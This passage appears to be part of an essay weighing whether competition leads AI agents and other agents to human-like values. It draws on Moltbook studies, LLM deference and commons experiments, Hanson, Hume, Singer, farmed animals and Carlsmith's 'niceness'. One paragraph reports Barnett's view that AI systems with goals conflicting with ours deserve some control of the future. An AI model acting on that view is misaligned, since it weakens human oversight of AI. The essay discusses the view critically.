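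Other analyses of Moltbook disagree about how human the agents' behaviour was. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after other agents had voted for their posts, and that they objected when others broke a community's norms. Both behaviours resemble a concern for approval. The agents also seldom let a personal quarrel escalate, and stopped replying instead. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covered about 185,000 active agents, found many of the statistical patterns of human online communities. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked for stable hierarchies of influence and growing agreement, as signs that the agents were adapting to their society, and found that they diverged starkly from human social life.

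Some of the disagreement comes from comparing patterns across a whole site with relationships between its members. A site can have a few hugely popular posts and many ignored ones, as human sites do, even if its members have no lasting relationships. *Form Without Function* (2026) also found that firm changes to the agents' instructions overnight changed how much they posted and voted. Their flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same and seemed to come from the underlying models. If the agents posted more after receiving votes because of their instructions, the finding in *MoltNet* is weak evidence about what they value.

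The lack of reciprocity on Moltbook is not strong evidence against Goetz either. An ignored agent lost nothing it needed, and many agents had no persistent memory of their dealings, though such memory is one of Millidge's six conditions. Moltbook therefore shows that, with little competition, human writing can produce fluent talk about institutions but few of the relationships that support them.

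### Status and power among language models

Experiments can control what language models know about each other. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two models rate the same film review from 0 to 1, showed them each other's ratings, and let them revise their own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved towards its partner's rating. In some trials, the instructions described one model as a senior expert and team leader and the other as a junior trainee.

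| First model and second model | Their roles | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Senior and junior | 24% | 59% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Senior and junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Junior and senior | 77% | 74% |
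| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | None given | 76% | 75% |

Identical models deferred at very different rates when they had different titles. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was paired with a stronger model, it deferred about three quarters of the time whatever its role, and Barkett concluded that differences in ability outweigh titles. But the stronger model deferred just as often when the two had equal roles, so ability did not create a ranking. A simpler explanation is that copies of one model often start with the same rating, so neither can move towards the other.

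Both models are small or old, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiment also tests whether models defer to a title, not whether they want one. It makes sense to give an expert's opinion more weight, and human writing is full of juniors who defer to seniors. These models could have learned the convention from that writing, whereas the Chicken players discovered it by competing.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), real power had larger effects than titles. Four copies of a model shared a pool of 120 units for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled after each round, up to the original 120, so the group could take 60 units a round without depleting the pool. In one version, all four were equal. In another, one was a king, who moved last, saw what the others had taken and could take everything that remained.

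When the agents were equals, five of the six models in the main comparison made the pool last all 12 rounds in every run. When there was a king, only GPT-4o did so in every run, while o3 did so in two of five runs and the other four models never did. This fits Millidge's condition of roughly equal power.

But not all the kings profited from their power. Four equal copies of GPT-5 earned about 925 points in total, or 231 each. With a king, the group's total averaged only 185, so a king who took all of it would still have earned less than each member of the equal group. These kings ruined the pool through poor judgement, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a far-sighted ruler would do.

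Other simulations build more of human life into the agents. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated village of 18 agents, with two families of six, plus six agents without relatives. The agents made 34% of their proposals for joint work within their own families and only 7% to the other family. If they had chosen partners at random, these figures would have been about 20% and 24%. Some agents also gained informal authority, mainly by making many proposals.

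The researchers did not program these results, but they gave the agents families and separate steps for judging emotions and morality. The models' training data also included a great deal of writing about families. The agents' preference for relatives therefore cannot show that agents without human influence would develop one.

Artificial agents trained without human data are too simple to show much beyond reciprocity and dominance, while those that can show friendship or loyalty learned about them from human writing. A better test would use capable agents that had developed language, or something like it, among themselves, in a world where they could make and break alliances. Any loyalty they developed could not have come from human writing.

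### Inheriting human values

The economist Robin Hanson expects AI systems to have much the same values as ours, but for a different reason from Goetz's. He thinks people will shape AI to fit into a society built for humans. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases Hanson's argument in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, based on a series of conversations Hanson recorded. According to this argument, AI systems that act as if they share our values sell better, so companies will make them act that way. Hanson compares this to how we raise children, by putting them in situations where they have to act as if they had our values until they really do.

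In Hanson's theory AI systems inherit their values from humans, whereas in Goetz's competition and intelligence lead different kinds of agents to similar values. If Hanson is right, AI systems should value loyalty and status even if competition alone would never have produced those values, so finding them would not support Goetz. Competition still plays a part in Hanson's account, because companies compete to please customers. Hanson also expects values to keep changing as conditions do. Those that serve a purpose should last, while those that are by-products of something else may disappear.

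In one of these conversations, the AI researcher Katja Grace doubted that behaviour was enough. When Hanson said that ChatGPT cares whether *Star Trek* is better than *Star Wars*, because people made it care, Grace replied that it can briefly pretend to. Hanson answered that its descendants would really care, and that people are no clearer about their own motives. They don't know, for example, whether they want profit in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to profit. Hanson has a fair point that intrinsic values are hard to tell from instrumental ones, but the difference still matters, because an agent that wants to be liked for its own sake will act differently from one that wants to be liked for profit once being liked stops being profitable.

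In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that Hanson reaches his conclusion too quickly. An AI trained to fit into the human economy may not have values like ours, since an agent with very different values could also do the job well. Carlsmith adds that those who worry most about AI, such as Yudkowsky, are concerned with how it is designed and what it will want, not with its being made of silicon.

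The comparison with children is the weakest part of Hanson's case. Children are born with human drives, including a wish for approval if Byrnes is right, which upbringing then shapes. An AI system starts without those drives, so similar pressure may produce human-like behaviour without the values. However, a language model starts with far more human culture than a newborn, and nobody yet knows how much that can make up for the missing drives.

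Hanson also expects laws and social pressure to keep AI systems from killing people or taking their property, as they restrain most humans now. Carlsmith objects that this assumes the same incentives will still work if AI systems hold most of the hard power.

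## Whether the values extend to those too weak to compete

Carlsmith's objection about hard power applies to anyone who can neither fight back nor offer something useful. In the discussion under *The UFAI among us*, one commenter wrote that by human values we mean how we treat things outside the competition, and cited a saying usually credited to Mahatma Gandhi, that we can judge a nation by how it treats its animals. The commenter pointed out that a machine that cared only about paper clips wouldn't punch you in the face if you could destroy it. Once it was stronger than everyone else, it would no longer have that reason to hold back.

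Goetz replied that he did not think he meant that, and did not see where the observation was leading. The answer was that human values could be specified by how they differ from optimal selfish competition. A shopkeeper who feeds a stray cat would then show a human value, but one who gives regular customers fair weight would not, because a selfish shopkeeper would do the same.

This subtraction removes most of Goetz's list, so it nearly makes his claim false by definition. It leaves cruelty as well as kindness, since people who torment a cat gain nothing by it. What remains may still come from competition. A newborn baby can neither help nor harm its parents, who would often be richer and better rested without it, but kin selection favours parents who look after it. Competition has therefore produced strong concern for the weakest humans, at least when they are one's own children.

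Elsewhere in the discussion, where he compared humans to cattle, Goetz said that people who deny that corporations share our values are asking whether corporations treat humans the way humans treat each other, which he called a "completely different question". A corporation with human-like values might be loyal only to other corporations. This reply is consistent, but it means that agents could have human-like values, as Goetz claims, and still be dangerous to us.

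### Hume's condition

The philosopher David Hume argued for a similar limit in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us, so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". They would have to give up whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would restrain us. Hume thought that we should treat them gently out of humanity, but that we would owe them no justice. He thought animals were in this position.

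Hume's *Treatise* named only two conditions for justice, moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness, as Annette Baier (1980) explains in *Hume on Resentment*. Baier thinks he later added a third condition, rough equality, because he had women in mind. The *Treatise* had a chapter on the special duties of chastity and modesty that society imposed on women, which raised the question of whether women had any part in making those rules.

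Baier also points out that rules can protect those who had no part in making them, as when adults agree on laws that give children rights. She therefore reads Hume as saying that the weak cannot depend on such protection, which is more plausible than saying they can never have it.

Hume put no similar condition on benevolence. In the *Enquiry* he wrote that the only real privilege of being great is to shelter people of lower standing. He also asked whether morality is the same for every intelligent being or depends on how humans are made. He answered that our final moral judgements probably rest on a feeling that nature has given the whole human species. If these views are correct, Goetz and Byrnes would each be partly right. Rules of justice could arise among any rational agents able to hurt one another, but kindness to the powerless would depend on human nature.

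### A bargain with someone powerless

A simple bargain shows why concern based on mutual advantage doesn't extend to those who can neither help nor harm others. Suppose Ann can produce 60 alone and 60 + *h* with Bea's help. Bea can produce nothing alone, but she can destroy *d* of what Ann has if they fail to agree. Ann would then end up with 60 − *d* and Bea with nothing, so together they gain *h* + *d* by agreeing. If they split this gain equally, as a standard theory of bargaining predicts, Bea gets (*h* + *d*)/2.

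| Bea can add | Bea can destroy | Bea gets | Ann gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 61 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Bea's share depends only on what she can add or destroy, however badly she needs a larger one. Her threats count as much as her help if Ann believes she would carry them out, and Bea's resentment makes that easier to believe.

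Bea may not even keep what she has. If she owns a cottage worth 10 that Ann could seize, and has nothing to add, an agreement only saves Ann from the damage Bea would do in retaliation. If that damage is 2, Bea ends up with 1, and if she can do no damage, she loses the whole cottage.

Being useful does not protect a weak agent if a stronger one can take its help by force. A dairy cow earns a farmer a lot of money, but she cannot withhold her milk until her conditions improve. Her usefulness gives the farmer a reason to keep her healthy enough to produce milk, but no reason to treat her better than that.

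The commenter who mentioned the paper-clip machine suggested one selfish reason to spare the weak. Among many powerful agents, one that is friendly to everybody may seem less threatening and find it easier to cooperate. Ann would then leave the cottage alone if seizing it would lose her more than 10 in dealings with others. But this works only if the others see what she did and take it as a sign of how she would treat them. People seldom refuse to do business with someone for eating pork, because they know the person treats pigs and business partners differently.

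The result changes if Ann cares about Bea for Bea's own sake. Suppose that doubling what a person has always adds the same amount to that person's satisfaction, and that Ann gives Bea's satisfaction a fifth of the weight she gives her own. Ann will then keep 50 of her 60 and give Bea 10, even if Bea can neither help nor harm her. If Ann is rich, even very slight concern can be enough to provide for Bea. With 60,000 and a weight of only 1%, Ann would give her about 594. But if Ann had equally strong rivals who gave nothing away, her generosity might slow her growth, and selection could gradually remove it.

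### The expanding circle

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer accepted that natural selection made people care about relatives and those who return favours, but argued that reasoning can extend this concern to others. In his account, members of a group have to defend their conduct to one another, and "it's good for me" persuades nobody else. They have to give reasons the others could accept, which means treating their own interests as no more important than anyone else's in the group. A thoughtful person will then ask why outsiders' interests should count for less.

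Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because someone who steps on may have to travel further than they intended. He took the image of the circle from the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who in 1869 described concern spreading from the family to a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals.

Intelligence helps agents find profitable bargains. If Singer is right, it should also push any agents who have to justify themselves towards impartial concern, whatever they are made of. This would support even the strongest version of Goetz's claim.

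The last step of Singer's argument is the hardest to defend, because the rule "everyone who can keep an agreement counts equally" is consistent but leaves out hens and babies. As Carlsmith describes in another essay, Yudkowsky doubts that reflection leads everyone to the same values, because failed predictions expose false beliefs but nothing similar corrects values. Bob and Sally may each want good things only for themselves without being mistaken about the world. Carlsmith notes that many people care most about themselves, their families and their communities, and thinks it would be convenient to assume that this partiality disappears on reflection.

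Human concern for others has widened in some respects. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% in 2021. But many of the groups that gained rights had also gained power. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that Western elites gave more people the vote in the nineteenth century largely to prevent revolution. Hume's condition could explain why they extended the vote even if they cared no more about those people than before.

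The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that accounts of moral progress overlook those who have lost people's moral concern, such as gods and dead ancestors. Some of these cases reflect changed beliefs about what exists more than changed values. For example, a person who stops leaving food for an ancestor's spirit may no longer believe the spirit exists.

### Farmed animals

Animals are a better test of Singer's argument because they will never vote, strike or start a revolution. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle and some other animals in 1822, and the European Union's ban on the barest cages for laying hens took full effect in 2012. The hens could not offer anything in return or threaten anyone, so mutual advantage between people and hens cannot explain the ban.

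Animal farming, however, expanded greatly over roughly the same period as American attitudes to marriage changed. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughtered under 7 billion chickens in 1961, roughly two for every person alive, and about 75 billion in 2022, more than nine per person. In Gallup's polls, 6% of Americans called themselves vegetarian in 1999 and 4% in 2023. Many people who dislike cruelty to animals still buy cheap meat, as we would expect if they gave animals' interests a little weight.

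Singer and two other philosophers, Eric Schwitzgebel and Bradford Cokelet, tested whether moral argument changes what people eat. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), they assigned 1,332 university students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group and 29% of the charity group agreed that eating meat from factory farms was wrong. In campus food receipts, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

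This is good evidence that reasons can influence people a little, even when the beneficiaries are powerless. But the students read an article written to persuade them, so the experiment does not show what they would have concluded by reasoning for themselves.

Another study suggests that concern for animals can shrink as people grow up. Matti Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked children aged five to nine and adults whom they would save if they could not save everyone. Most of the children would save ten pigs rather than one human, while almost all the adults would save one human rather than 100 pigs. Adults generally reason better than young children, so better reasoning does not automatically extend concern to animals. The researchers thought people probably learn from society to value humans so far above animals.

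### Niceness

Carlsmith uses "niceness" to mean giving other agents' preferences some intrinsic weight. This trait could protect the weak when their own power does not. If aliens do not want to die, a nice agent treats that as a reason not to kill them, even if it is strong enough to get away with it.

His example comes from a conversation in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped inside a computer belonging to very slow aliens, whose society had something like factory farming. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman, being nice, would not simply slaughter the aliens to escape.

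Niceness differs from wanting the best possible world. A utilitarian who cared only about total pleasure might, with enough power, replace everyone alive with whatever arrangement of matter produced pleasure most efficiently. Niceness also does not require satisfying every preference, since a nice person can refuse to help a sadist.

Carlsmith also imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend most of their money on paper clips. Their neighbours may find this strange but have nothing to fear from it, and Carlsmith thinks a liberal society should leave such people alone. A corporation could have all six values on Goetz's list and be a much worse neighbour. Whether a stronger agent gives any weight to what those without power want may matter more to them than whether it shares their values.

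Carlsmith does not claim that many kinds of agents would come to be nice, and Yudkowsky doubts it.

Millidge said that when competition relaxes, values tend to drift at random, usually for the worse. One commenter agreed, but thought that competition doesn't systematically produce goodness either, because no natural force does. The commenter called this outlook "deep atheism", a term borrowed from Carlsmith. Another commenter asked whether competition had produced goodness only among humans of similar power, a condition Millidge himself sets, and found our treatment of other species discouraging.

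Parental care and the laws against cruelty show that concern for the weak can arise. The critics do not dispute this, but they deny that it arises systematically enough to count on, and the history of farming is strong evidence for their view.

### Values and moral status

One of Millidge's commenters could imagine machines with something like trust, reputation and affection, but saw no good reason to expect that affection to include humans. The commenter was glad that corporations have reputations and can make agreements, because this helps people coordinate, but did not care about any corporation for its own sake. The commenter wrote that a world containing only corporations would be "a dead one". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a similar possible society, full of economic and technological marvels but with nobody to enjoy them.

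The comment separates an agent's values from its moral status. An agent has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, so that harming it can wrong it. A newborn baby doesn't care about alliances or independence, but most people think it matters as much as any adult. A corporation may pursue both, but dissolving it seems to wrong only the people who depend on it.

The usual explanation is that the baby can feel and the corporation cannot. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Some philosophers think having desires is enough to matter morally, even without feeling. On that view, we would need to know whether a corporation really has desires or only behaves as if it did.

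AI could separate the two questions further. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett expects that even AI systems whose goals conflict with ours will probably be conscious and share human social and moral concepts. He sees little reason to think they deserve life and liberty less than we do, and would give them some control of the future, as he would human children who did not share all his values. These two expectations support different conclusions, since an AI's ability to suffer would be a reason not to torment it, however alien its values, while its understanding of and respect for human morality would be a reason to trust it with power, even if it felt nothing.

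Evidence for Goetz's claim could not show that these agents matter morally, because it is evidence about how they behave, not about what they feel.

The commenter could still be wrong about corporations. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), Schwitzgebel argued that a large country has the features materialists usually take as signs of consciousness in animals. Its people exchange huge amounts of information, and as a group they monitor their surroundings and respond to threats. Most people find the conclusion absurd, and Schwitzgebel offered it partly to show how strange the truth about consciousness may be. But someone who thinks hardware makes no difference to consciousness needs to explain why a brain can be conscious but a country or a large enough company cannot.
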